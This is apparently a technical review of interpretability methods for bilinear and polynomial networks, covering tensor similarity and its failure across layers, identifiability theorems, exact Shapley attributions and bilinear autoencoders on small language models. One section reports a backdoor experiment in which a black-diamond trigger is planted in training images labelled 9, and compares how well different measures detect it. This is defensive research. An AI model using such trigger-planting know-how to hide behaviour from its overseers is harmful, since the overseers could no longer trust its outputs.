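Pairing i with j and k with l contributes the product of the traces, where the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Each of the other pairings contributes ⟨A, B⟩, so

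mean of f(x)g(x) = 2⟨A, B⟩ + tr(A)tr(B)

The trace term matters for functions like x₁² and x₂². Their matrices have no nonzero entries in common, so plain tensor similarity is 0. The Gaussian version is 1/3 because neither output is ever negative, so they partly agree.

With full symmetrisation, both versions equal 1 in exactly the same cases and differ only in how they score functions that aren't equivalent, although Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call the Gaussian version a stricter notion of equivalence. The formula also needs a correction if the input includes a constant, because the mean of 1⁴ is 1, not 3.

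### Two layers break the guarantee

A deep network has too many input copies to symmetrise fully, and doing so would also destroy the tree structure that makes the recursion possible. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore symmetrise one layer at a time. A small example shows that this isn't enough for networks with the same tree structure, contrary to their claim.

Take a first layer with three outputs:

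h₁ = x₁x₂, h₂ = x₁², h₃ = x₂²

Let one network output h₁² and another output h₂h₃. Both compute x₁²x₂². Their unfolded tensors have four indices, two for each branch below the second layer:

| Positions | h₁² = (x₁x₂)² | h₂h₃ = x₁²·x₂² | After full symmetrisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,22 and 22,11 | 0 | ½ | 1/6 |
| 12,12 and 12,21 and 21,12 and 21,21 | ¼ | 0 | 1/6 |

The two middle columns are already symmetric layer by layer, so swapping the indices within a pair, or swapping the pairs, changes nothing. But turning 12,12 into 11,22 would require moving an index from one pair to the other, which this symmetry doesn't allow. The two tensors have no nonzero entries in common, so their inner product is 0. Tensor similarity is therefore 0 for two networks that compute the same function, when it should be 1.

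The difference h₁² − h₂h₃ outputs zero for every input, but its tensor has four entries of ¼ and two of −½, so its squared norm is 4/16 + 2/4 = ¾. Adding multiples of this difference to a network changes the tensor without changing the function. For example, 2h₂h₃ − h₁² still computes x₁²x₂², but its tensor's similarity to that of h₁² is −1/3.

The problem grows with depth. Symmetrising layer by layer covers 8 of the 24 orderings of the four input copies in a two-layer network, but only 128 of the 40,320 orderings of the eight copies in a three-layer network.

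The example becomes an everyday case when x₂ is replaced with the constant input. The first-layer outputs are then x₁, x₁² and 1. One network passes x₁ through the first layer and squares it in the second, while the other squares it in the first layer and multiplies by 1 in the second. Both output x₁², but their similarity is 0. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' measure therefore depends here on how a mechanism is distributed across layers, which they say a good measure shouldn't do.

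If the layerwise score is 1, the tensors are proportional, so the functions are too, but a lower score doesn't prove that the functions differ. To test for exact equality, one can run both networks on the same random input, because two different polynomials almost never agree at a randomly chosen point. This test doesn't measure how similar the functions are.

### What this does to ODT rankings

ODT has the same weakness, because Dooms and colleagues also symmetrise each layer separately. Suppose a network has the same first layer as before and the output

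y = 3h₂² + 4(h₁² − h₂h₃)

The part in brackets is always zero, so the network computes 3x₁⁴. One direction, x₁², is enough to compute this exactly, but ODT finds three, with singular values 4, 2 and 1. The squares of these values add up to 21, of which 9 comes from 3x₁⁴ and 12 from the part in brackets.

The top-ranked direction isn't x₁² either. It is (2x₁² − x₂²)/√5, and keeping only this direction leaves the output 0.8(2x₁² − x₂²)²:

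| Input (x₁, x₂) | Full network | Top direction only |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0.8 |

ODT's error bound still holds, but its ranking is of this network's coefficients, and another network that computes the same function could have a different ranking. The effective dimensions found in the house-number classifier could also differ in another network with the same function.

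We don't know how much of a trained network's norm has no effect on its outputs in this way. The classifier's measured accuracy after truncation is reassuring because it depends only on outputs. The classifier's first two layers are also nearly linear, so there are few products of products to get wrong. However, a nearly linear layer leaves open which layer does a multiplication.

### How often do functions determine their weights?

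Mathematicians call a network identifiable if its function determines its weights, apart from harmless changes such as permutation and scaling. The counterexample can't occur with identifiable networks, because two that compute the same function would have equivalent weights and therefore the same layerwise tensor.

The study of this question for polynomial networks goes back to *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kileel, Trager and Bruna, 2019), which treats a network as a map from weights to polynomials and proposes measuring its expressive power by the dimension of the set of functions it can reach. If that dimension is as large as the number of weights allows, after subtracting the scalings, then almost every function has only finitely many inequivalent weight settings. *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (Finkel, Rodriguez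 and colleagues, 2024) proves that networks with equal widths reach this maximum for any power activation of degree above one.

*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose activation function is a power, such as squaring. It shows that if every pair of neighbouring layers has finitely many weight settings for almost every function, even with the pair's inputs restricted to the narrowest width so far, then so does the whole network. This condition holds for squaring networks that have at least two outputs and whose layers never get wider. But if a squaring layer with d inputs has more than d(d + 1)/2 units, the function can't determine its weights.

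Even when only finitely many weight settings compute a function, up to permutation and scaling, there can be more than one. Usevich and colleagues give an example of two networks that both output (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One network first squares x₁ and x₂. The other first squares x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and obtains the second output as (x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)². No permutation or scaling turns one into the other. The layerwise recursion gives this pair a similarity of 4/√96, or about 0.41, although the functions are identical.

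They conjecture that almost all weights avoid such cases, but haven't proved it for deep networks. Massarenti and Mella (2025), in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*, prove uniqueness for almost all weights when there are at least two outputs. Their theorem requires a power of at least 2n − 1 for a layer of width n, so it doesn't cover squaring, and a layer of width 256 would need the 511th power. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, allow more general polynomials, also of very high degree, and show that almost every function has finitely many weight settings. The exceptions include networks with inactive neurons.

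Skip connections, such as a transformer's residual stream, greatly reduce this ambiguity. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) proves that for squaring networks with skip connections, equal widths and no biases, almost all weights are unique up to the signs of the rows. The skip connection carries the original coordinates through the network, so we can no longer permute or rescale hidden units freely. But some special weights are still not unique. In one of the paper's two-layer examples, either layer can compute the square of x₂, which is the same ambiguity as with x₁² above. In another, the output depends only on α² + β², where α is a weight in the first layer and β one in the second, so a circle of weights gives the same function.

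These theorems apply to bilinear networks only indirectly. We can write each product as a difference of two squares, which turns a bilinear layer into a squaring layer with twice as many units. The output weights of those units come in equal and opposite pairs, so they aren't typical in the theorems' sense.

A more serious problem is that "almost all weights" may not include trained ones. Usevich and colleagues show that if a network has even one more hidden unit than its function needs, infinitely many inequivalent settings of the weights compute that function. The house-number classifier can lose 70% of its dimensions without losing accuracy, so it must be close to having spare units. That is enough to cause problems, because tensor similarity changes smoothly with the weights. If we slightly perturb the two networks that compute x₁²x₂², their functions may differ, but their outputs remain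 almost identical and their similarity remains near 0.

### Forgetting and relearning a digit

Most of the experiments by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use networks with one bilinear layer, where symmetrisation is complete and the counterexample doesn't apply.

In one experiment, researchers trained a house-number classifier in stages, with 20 passes through the data at each stage. They started with the digits 0 to 4 and added the others one by one. After adding 9, they continued training on all the digits as a control, then removed 9 from the training data, and finally put it back. Without examples of 9, a network tends to lose the ability to recognize it, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

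Tensor similarity separated the training stages that included class 9 from those that didn't. For the class 9 output alone, the network after removal resembled the networks from before class 9 was introduced. Those networks had nearly zero similarity to the ones trained on class 9. Comparing raw weights or outputs on real images gave a much weaker pattern. The control stage grouped with the other stages that included class 9, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result.

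The researchers also trained a second network from a different random starting point, first without 9 and then with it, and subtracted the earlier tensor from the later one. The first network's similarity to this difference fell when that network forgot 9 and recovered when it relearned 9. This is a good test of the method because the hidden units of separately trained networks don't correspond.

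### Modular addition

Another experiment trained a single bilinear layer to add two numbers modulo 113, so the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 113. Networks often memorise the training examples for this task long before they can solve new ones. This delayed improvement is called grokking. The networks eventually learn to represent numbers as waves of particular frequencies.

Tensor similarity between checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) showed three phases: the random start, memorisation and the final solution. The function kept changing after accuracy on new examples had reached 100%, so an accuracy curve can't show these later changes. The network's frequencies settled only near the end of training.

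### A planted trigger

For the backdoor experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues added the black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelled those images as 9. The classifier then labelled 96% of images with the diamond as 9, and its accuracy on clean test images was 81%.

To measure how visible the change was, they took the average similarity between checkpoints from the same side of the change and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints from opposite sides:

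| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Whole tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensors for class 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The backdoor is easiest to detect from the model's outputs, but only for someone who already has the trigger. Without the trigger, tensor similarity works better than the alternatives, and computing it for each class could show where to look. For the whole tensor, though, it does only modestly better than raw weights. It also requires checkpoints from before the attack, which someone who downloads only the finished model doesn't have. A low score shows that something changed, but not whether the change was malicious.

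### The language model

The counterexample could affect only the experiment with the two-layer attention-only language model. Some of the sharp transitions between the model's checkpoints might come from a computation moving between layers while the function stayed the same.

The researchers also measured similarity between outputs on random Gaussian inputs, which should resemble tensor similarity if the Gaussian formula carried over to this model. But they report that only tensor similarity clearly separated the later checkpoints. The mismatch might come from symmetrising layer by layer, or from the trace terms that the recursion leaves out. It might also be sampling noise, because two layers of bilinear attention compute polynomials of degree up to 25, and a few unusually large inputs can dominate the average of such a polynomial. Repeating the comparison on a one-layer version with many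 more samples would help separate these explanations.

### Inputs that aren't Gaussian

Real inputs aren't Gaussian, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well tensor similarity predicts output similarity on other distributions. They trained small one-layer networks to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers. For each of nine input distributions, they trained five networks, saved each at 14 points during training, and compared the two measures across pairs of saved networks.

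The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions, including a bimodal one, a sparse one and one with correlated inputs. It fell to 0.61 when the last number was always −10 and the others were Gaussian. The researchers attribute this to the last number almost never being the second-largest, so the network learns never to choose that position and many of its weights stop mattering. The size of the −10 may also contribute, because its square is 100 while the squares of the other inputs average 1. The coefficient of that square therefore affects the outputs far more than tensor similarity assumes.

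On distributions symmetric around zero, the networks' accuracy was only about 50% or less. They had no biases, so they gave the same answer for x and −x, even though reversing the signs changes which number is second-largest. The low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, but a test with four inputs is weak evidence about photographs, whose 1,024 pixels are strongly correlated.

### Is ignoring the data a strength?

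The choice of measure depends on what the comparison is for. Someone looking for hidden behaviour needs a measure that includes inputs missing from the dataset, as the backdoor experiment shows.

The drawback of tensor similarity is that it counts inputs nobody will ever use as much as real ones. For example, the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) has a tensor similarity of 0.994 to its best rank-one approximation, although that approximation is useless for inputs of the form (a, −a).

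Modular addition is a less artificial case. Each input has a single 1 among its first 113 entries and another among its last 113, with zeros everywhere else. The product of two different entries from the same half is therefore always zero. Without biases, each output has 25,651 coefficients, and 12,656 of them multiply these zero products. Two networks could differ in nearly half their coefficients and still give the same answer to every sum.

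We can include data without giving up the algebra by using its covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary and which ones vary together. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance Σ, the formula becomes

mean of f(x)g(x) = 2 tr(AΣBΣ) + tr(AΣ)tr(BΣ)

In a deep network, starting the recursion with Σ instead of the identity matrix weights the inputs in a similar way. Multiplying the embedding by a square root of Σ before running ODT would do the same for ODT's rankings. Weighting by Σ could still reveal some backdoors. For example, the corner pixels vary in ordinary photographs, so the coefficients that detect a black diamond there would keep some weight.

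But covariance describes only pairs of inputs, and a product of two quadratic functions depends on four at a time. In modular addition, the covariance matrix can't encode the fact that two entries from the same half are never both 1. A Gaussian with the right covariance would sometimes make both large, so the irrelevant coefficients would still count. Correcting this requires averages of products of four inputs for a quadratic, and of sixteen for a three-layer χ-net. At that point it is easier to run both networks on the data and compare their outputs, then use tensor similarity to look for differences that didn't appear on the data.

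## Exact explanations of single predictions

When a classifier mislabels a photograph, we may want to know which learned patterns, or which parts of the photograph, produced that answer. With a bilinear layer, we can split the score for one input into contributions that add up exactly to that score.

Suppose the score is x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂². The interaction matrix Q is

```
1   2
2   1
```

Its eigenvalues are 3 and −1, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. For the input (3, 1), the score is 22, and there are two natural ways to split it:

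| Split by | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector, λ(v·x)² | 24 and −2 | 22 |
| Input pair | 9 from x₁², 12 from x₁x₂, 1 from x₂² | 22 |

The eigenvectors show which patterns the layer responded to, and the pairs show which inputs it combined. But a 28 × 28 pixel image has 307,720 pairs, including each pixel paired with itself, so we usually want one number per pixel. To get that, we have to decide how to split the 12 between x₁ and x₂.

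### Dividing the credit among inputs

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a standard way to do this. Start with every input at a baseline value, such as zero, and switch the inputs to their real values one at a time. Each switch changes the output. An input's Shapley value is the change it causes, averaged over every possible order of switching:

φᵢ = Σ_S |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

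Here S runs over all sets of inputs that don't contain i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their real values. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

The difficulty is that n inputs form 2ⁿ sets, or about 10²³⁶ for 784 pixels. For a general model, any of these sets could give an output that can't be predicted from the others, so programs usually sample some sets and estimate the rest.

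For a quadratic, we can do the averaging by hand. With a zero baseline, switching on input i adds

Qᵢᵢxᵢ² + 2 Σ_(j in S) Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

In a random order, each other input j comes before i half the time. The average therefore keeps half of each 2Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, which leaves

φᵢ = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ = xᵢ(Qx)ᵢ

Multiplying Q by x once gives the exact Shapley values of all the inputs. In the example, Qx = (5, 7), so the values are 3 × 5 = 15 and 1 × 7 = 7. Going through both orders gives the same result:

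| Order | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 9 | 13 |
| x₂ first | 21 | 1 |
| Average | 15 | 7 |

If the layer has biases, the constant input should stay on throughout. Treating it as one more input to switch on would give it half the credit for every linear term.

The choice of baseline matters more. For a baseline b, the same argument gives xᵢ the value (xᵢ − bᵢ)(Q(x + b))ᵢ. With b = (1, 1), the values in the example change from 15 and 7 to 16 and 0, because x₂ is already at its baseline. In an image with a black background, a zero baseline gives every black pixel a value of zero, so an explanation of why a digit is a 5 and not a 9 can't attribute anything to the gap that a 9 would have closed.

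A common alternative, used in SHAP, is to average over baselines drawn from a dataset. For a quadratic, this requires only the mean of each input and the mean product of each pair of inputs, so it is still exact and takes little compute.

### Two handwritten digits and a house number

Pearce and colleagues trained a classifier with one bilinear layer on MNIST and applied the split by eigenvector to two of the test images. One is a 2 that looks rather like a 7, and the model labels it a 7. The strongest eigenvectors for 2 respond to a curved top and a line along the bottom, and this 2 has only part of each. Its flat top and steep diagonal match the strongest eigenvector for 7 better. Negative contributions matter little here.

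In the other image, a badly drawn 5, the negative contributions decide the outcome. The positive contributions are about equal for 5, 6 and 8, but the negative ones lower the score for 5 by far the least, so the model classifies the image correctly.

Because the split is exact, it also predicts the effect of changing the image. Adding a mask m changes an eigenvector's contribution from λ(v·x)² to λ(v·x + v·m)². Pearce and colleagues built masks that activate one eigenvector of a chosen digit without activating the other leading ones. Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy more, and made the model answer 3 more often, than the same masks with their pixels shuffled. This is better evidence than two hand-picked images that the eigenvectors matter.

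A harder case from the house-number classifier of Dooms and colleagues is a 3 that looks almost like a 9, possibly because the image was converted to greyscale. The largest positive contribution comes from a feature for 9, but many small negative contributions lower the score for 9, so 3 narrowly gets the highest score.

In an invented example, the score for 3 is 2.2. The strongest feature adds 5 to the score for 9, and a hundred others subtract 0.03 each, so the total for 9 is 2 and the model answers 3. A short explanation that listed only the five largest contributions to the score for 9 would add up to 4.88, wrongly suggesting that the model answered 9.

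Small terms can add up like this because a square is never negative, so an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue either lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, whatever the input. Negative terms therefore never cancel each other.

The tail of small contributions must rarely decide a prediction on MNIST, because Pearce and colleagues found that keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. But people mostly want explanations for mistakes and close calls, where small contributions are most likely to matter. One remedy would be to decompose the difference between the top two classes' scores and list the contributions, largest first, until the remainder is too small to reverse the result. The length of that list would measure how short an explanation of each image can be without being misleading.

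The house-number explanation is also less exact than the MNIST ones. The score splits exactly at the last bilinear layer into terms λ(v·h)², where h is that layer's input. Dooms and colleagues instead compare the photograph with features traced back to pixels, which leaves out the products in the earlier layers. They also describe multiplying each eigenvalue by v·x rather than (v·x)². If that is what they computed, the contributions wouldn't add up to the score even in a one-layer model.

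### Shapley values for tensor networks

The formula xᵢ(Qx)ᵢ works only for quadratics. With a zero baseline, Shapley values divide each term of a higher-degree polynomial equally among the different inputs in it, so x₁ and x₂ each get half of x₁⁵x₂³. A three-layer χ-net with 1,024 input pixels can have about 3 × 10¹⁹ terms, far too many to go through one by one.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) proves that computing SHAP values for arbitrary tensor networks is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which almost certainly takes exponential time in the worst case. But for tensor trains, the paper gives an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time if the data distribution is also a tensor train. With enough parallel processors, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs.

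The algorithm relies on the weights in the Shapley formula depending only on how many inputs are in S. A chain of small tensors can count these inputs one position at a time. Another small tensor at each position switches between the input's real value and one drawn from the data. Joining these tensors to the model's chain and the distribution's chain, position by position, gives a single chain with larger bonds. Multiplying along it sums over all 2ⁿ sets at once.

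Decision trees, ensembles of trees, linear models and linear recurrent networks can be rewritten as tensor trains, so the result covers them too. Marzouk and colleagues also studied binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Computing SHAP values for these networks is hard even with a single hidden layer, but takes polynomial time if the width is fixed. This is practical only for small widths, because converting the network to a tensor train takes time proportional to Rᵂ, where W is the width and R is a threshold in the neurons. Even with R = 2, Rᵂ is about 10⁷⁷ for a width of 256.

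None of this covers χ-nets yet. Marzouk and colleagues leave tree-shaped networks to future work. Every leaf of a χ-net also receives the whole image, so switching off one pixel changes the input to every leaf.

### Exact for the surrogate

For other models, one can fit a tensor network that approximates the model and explain the network instead. TN-SHAP, introduced in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026), does this near a chosen input. In this network, each feature has its own leaf, which receives the feature's value (sometimes after a small learned transformation) and a constant 1.

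To find the Shapley value of feature i, TN-SHAP multiplies every other feature's value by t and its constant by 1 + t. It then subtracts the output with i switched off from the output with i switched on. The result is a polynomial in t, and the coefficient of tˢ is the total change that i causes when it joins sets of size s. For x₁ in the two-input example, the polynomial is 9 + 21t. The 9 is the change when x₁ comes first and the 21 is the change when it comes second, so averaging them gives 15 again. (The paper's pseudocode omits the factor 1 + t. Followed literally, it would give 10.5.)

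A polynomial with n coefficients is determined by its values at n points, so each feature needs 2n runs of the surrogate. For 50 features, that is 5,000 runs in total instead of about 10¹⁵.

The Shapley values are exact for the surrogate. If the surrogate is within ε of the model for every set of features, its Shapley values are within 2ε of the model's, and the bound doubles with each additional feature in an interaction. But confirming ε would mean checking all 2ⁿ sets, which the method is designed to avoid.

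With few features, one can compute the model's true values and compare. Heidari and colleagues did so for small neural networks trained on tabular data. These are the cosine similarities to the true values on a diabetes dataset, next to those of KernelSHAP-IQ, a method based on sampling:

| | TN-SHAP | KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 queries | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
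| Pairs | 0.637 | 0.498 | 0.633 |
| Triples | 0.143 | 0.085 | 0.175 |

The surrogate's values are excellent for single features, mediocre for pairs and almost useless for triples, even though the calculation on the surrogate is exact in all three rows. The sampling method is also less accurate for interactions. For a bilinear layer, the pair contributions come from the model's own matrix, so they don't have this approximation error.

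Heidari and colleagues report that TN-SHAP is 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ. For single features in this table, TN-SHAP took 2.8 milliseconds per input, while sampling with 100 queries took 87.5. TN-SHAP's time rises to 68.2 milliseconds when it includes each input's share of the time spent fitting the surrogate, so most of the speed advantage disappears unless many inputs share one surrogate.

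### A new linear operator for every input

One can also compute exact contributions for an ordinary transformer without a surrogate. In *TensorLens*, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) run the model on an input and record everything that makes it nonlinear: the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation, and the ratio of each activation function's output to its input. (For a ReLU, these ratios are the mask of ones and zeros that Sharkey described.) With those values fixed, the rest of the transformer is linear and can be written as a four-index tensor that connects every dimension of every input token to every dimension of every output token. This tensor gives each token's contribution to a chosen class score, and the contributions add up to the score exactly, apart from biases.

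The operator is valid only for that input. In the two-input example, the score xᵀQx can likewise be written as (Qx)·x, and at (3, 1) the factor Qx is (5, 7). Keeping Qx fixed at that value gives the linear function 5x₁ + 7x₂, whose terms at (3, 1) are the Shapley values, 15 and 7. At (1, 1), this function gives 12 instead of the true score, 6, while the matrix Q gives the correct score at both points.

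Atad and colleagues prove a bound on the error when the input changes, but the bound includes the change in the transformer's own output, which is what one would want to predict. Freezing the attention weights also leaves out part of the explanation. If a word matters mainly because it makes a head attend to a different word, the method attributes its effect to the second word.

The operators are still informative about the inputs they come from. When Atad and colleagues masked the parts of an image or text that the tensor ranked as most important, the internal state of image classifiers and BERT-style models changed more than when they used rankings based on attention alone. Results for models that predict the next token were less clear. Size is also a limit, since the full tensor for BERT-Base and a 128-token text has nearly 10 billion entries. The experiments stop at models of about a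 billion parameters.

### Explanations that people can use

Pearce and colleagues concede that their explanations are generally less "human-friendly" than those of other methods. Neither they nor Dooms and colleagues tested their explanations on people, but there is a human study of a closely related model. In *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022) trained classifiers whose scores combine a linear part with a low-rank quadratic part, a sum of terms λ(u·x)². One task was to identify bird species from 278 named attributes, such as beak shape, which a separate network had detected in the photographs.

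Participants first studied eight birds with explanations of the model's predictions. They then saw explanations for five new birds, without the photographs, and guessed which of two species the model had chosen. Each explanation listed the seven largest contributions from single attributes or pairs. The researchers used the first guess to screen out careless participants and scored the other four:

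| Explanation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Quadratic model | 71% |
| Linear model | 67% |
| Neural network explained by LIME, which fits a linear surrogate | 65% |

The statistical evidence for the advantage over LIME is strong, while the evidence for the advantage over the linear model is weaker (p = 0.04). Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and even with the best explanations people were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Anyone with the full list of contributions could have added them up and been right every time.

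For both the quadratic model and LIME, accuracy was highest when Dubey and colleagues showed seven terms and fell when they showed more. A version of the bird classifier that kept only 6% of the possible pairwise interactions stayed competitive, but it still had about 2,300 of them.

The study tested contributions from named attributes, so we can't infer from it how well people would do with eigenvectors drawn as images. Researchers could use the same task for digits by showing people the seven largest eigenvector contributions without the photograph and asking which digit the model chose. For the house number that looks like a 9, people would probably say 9.

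## Quadratic features as a way to read ordinary models

Interaction matrices and ODT apply to networks built from products, and most language models in use aren't built that way. Converting a model's MLPs to bilinear layers changes the model researchers wanted to understand. Bilinear autoencoders leave the model unchanged and apply the same algebra to its activations. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) tried them on a small Qwen model in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* develops the method further.

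The motivation for quadratic features is that a sparse autoencoder gives each feature a single direction, and some concepts seem to need more than one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts such as days, ages and colours along curved shapes (manifolds). When they moved an activation gradually from one value of a concept to the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly. Sparse autoencoders tend to split such a shape into many features, each covering part of it.

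### Reconstructing products

An activation vector x with d entries gives a d × d matrix xxᵀ, which holds the product of every pair of entries. For x = (3, 1), it is

```
9   3
3   1
```

A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs this matrix instead of x. Each feature has a symmetric matrix Wᵢ and a score zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx, just like one output of a bilinear layer. The reconstruction adds up the same matrices, weighted by their scores:

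xxᵀ ≈ z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + …

Suppose the only feature is W = wwᵀ, with w = (1, 1)/√2. Its score is 8, so every entry of the reconstruction is 4. The squared error is 36, compared with a squared norm of 100 for xxᵀ.

An ordinary autoencoder with more features than inputs could copy x if nothing forced its features to be sparse. Here, copying isn't possible because the 1,024 entries in a Qwen 3.5 (0.8B) activation form 524,800 distinct products, more than the autoencoder's 8,192 features.

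Training doesn't require building the large matrices, because the squared error equals zᵀKz − 2|z|² + |x|⁴, where K contains the inner products between the features' matrices. In the example, the error is 64 − 128 + 100 = 36. Each autoencoder takes about 15 minutes to train on one consumer GPU.

A penalty encourages each feature to score highly on few tokens. It subtracts a learned offset from the feature's scores across a batch, then takes the ratio of their L1 norm to their L2 norm. Effective dimension is the square of the same ratio. Because the ratio doesn't depend on scale, the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty by shrinking all the scores.

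### Lines, ellipses and hyperbolas

The three variants differ in how complicated a feature's matrix can be:

| Variant | Matrix of a feature |
|---|---|
| Atomic | One square, wwᵀ |
| Composite | A weighted sum of a few terms from a shared list |
| Quadratic | A weighted sum of any number of terms from the list |

The composite variant keeps only 0.1% of the mixing weights, so each feature uses an average of about 16 of the 16,384 terms in the list.

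The eigenvalues of the matrix determine the shape of the region a feature detects. These are examples in two dimensions, with a threshold of 4:

| Score | Eigenvalues | Where the score is 4 | Score at (3, 0) | At (0, 3) | At (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² | 1, 0 | The lines x₁ = 2 and x₁ = −2 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| x₁² + 4x₂² | 1, 4 | An ellipse that reaches 2 along x₁ and 1 along x₂ | 9 | 36 | 25 |
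| x₁² − 4x₂² | 1, −4 | A hyperbola that crosses the x₁ axis at 2 and −2 | 9 | −36 | −7 |

An atomic feature can produce only the pair of lines, and it exceeds the threshold outside them. Composite and quadratic features can produce all three shapes. The boundary crosses an eigenvector with positive eigenvalue λ at a distance of √(4/λ) from the origin, so we can also read the shape's size from the weights.

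It is more accurate to say that a sum of two squares detects one direction *or* the other, because the point (3, 0) passes the threshold for the ellipse with nothing along x₂. The researchers describe it as detecting one direction *and* the other. The hyperbola detects x₁ without much x₂. An "and" needs a product such as x₁x₂, which has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, as do the hyperbola and the negation circuit.

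If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, one feature with two equal eigenvalues can cover all seven. Its score is the same everywhere on the circle, so it can indicate that the text is about a day but not which one. To find the day, we have to project the activation onto the two eigenvectors.

The researchers also argue that atomic features are naturally much more selective than linear ones. For random unit vectors with 1,024 entries, they calculate that (w·x)² exceeds ½ about 10⁵⁶ times less often than w·x does. However, (w·x)² exceeds ½ only when w·x is above 0.71 or below −0.71, which is a stricter threshold than the linear feature's 0.5. If both features use the same cutoff for w·x, the atomic feature fires twice as often, because it also responds to negative values beyond the cutoff.

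### Results on Qwen 3.5

Autoencoders were trained on every second layer of Qwen 3.5 (0.8B). The quadratic variant had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by the composite and then the atomic variant. Results on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B were similar. This order is expected, since each variant can reproduce the stricter ones.

Bilinear autoencoders also reconstructed the products better than an ordinary sparse autoencoder in most layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sparse autoencoder was trained to reconstruct x rather than xxᵀ and could use only 32 features per token, a limit the bilinear autoencoders did not have.

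Many composite features have recognisable subjects. One responds to years and another to references to the United States. A third scores positively on "for instance" and "for example" and negatively on "for" in other contexts. These examples are hand-picked. About 10% of the features respond so broadly that the researchers call them uninteresting. In the earlier study, Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates by eye and saw nonlinear structure in roughly half.

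### When low rank has to be imposed

In layer 18, five dimensions were enough to capture most composite features well. The unconstrained quadratic features were consistently high-rank, and most used nearly all the available dimensions. The researchers conclude that low-rank structure doesn't emerge here unless the autoencoder requires it.

The constraint therefore explains much of the composite result. With about 16 terms per feature, the average rank can't be much above 30, regardless of the activations. Needing five dimensions out of about 30 is much less remarkable than needing five out of 1,024.

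But the high ranks don't prove that the activations lack simple structure. Consider two features with the scores x₁² and x₂². We could replace them with

(x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2

Both pairs give exactly the same reconstruction for every input, but the original features have rank one and the replacements have rank two. Mixing thousands of features in this way could give them all a high rank. Only the sparsity penalty favours one mixture over another, and it rewards selective scores, not low rank.

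As in the bilinear language models, the rank depends on which features we choose. So finding low rank in one set of features doesn't mean that a method not designed to look for low rank will also find it. O'Desky also found that the matrices of trained attention heads in ordinary language models generally have a large effective rank.

Evidence from image models suggests that concepts can nevertheless be low-dimensional. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders whose features are small blocks of directions that switch on and off together. A web summary by Fel, Kowal and Byun, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, reports that blocks rarely used more than about four of their 16 available dimensions, well below the method's limit on block size. Language models may differ.

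### Similar subspaces, different features

If many mixtures give the same reconstruction, separately trained autoencoders might learn different mixtures. The researchers compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. After they matched the features as well as possible, individual features agreed by only 15–50%, but the subspaces they span agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity was similar.

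Dooms and Gauderis had found the same pattern. Basic versions of their autoencoder that differed only in random seed were over 99% similar as a whole. Individual features scored 0.5–0.6 in a comparison across sparsity penalties, but an autoencoder compared with itself scores only 0.65–0.8 on that measure because its features overlap.

The newer paper's formula for the overall comparison has a mistake. It compares the matrices of inner products between each autoencoder's own features, but these matrices don't show which inputs the features respond to. Suppose one autoencoder has only the feature x₁² and another has only x₂². Each matrix is then the single number 1, so the formula gives 100% similarity, although the autoencoders have nothing in common. The formula in the 2025 paper compares the reconstructions and correctly gives 0%. If the mistake is only in the printed formula, the 90% figure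 is unaffected, but the code is worth checking.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders have the same problem with individual features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large autoencoders on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds and found that only 30% of the features were shared. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved shapes may be one reason, since different sets of features can cover the same shape equally well.

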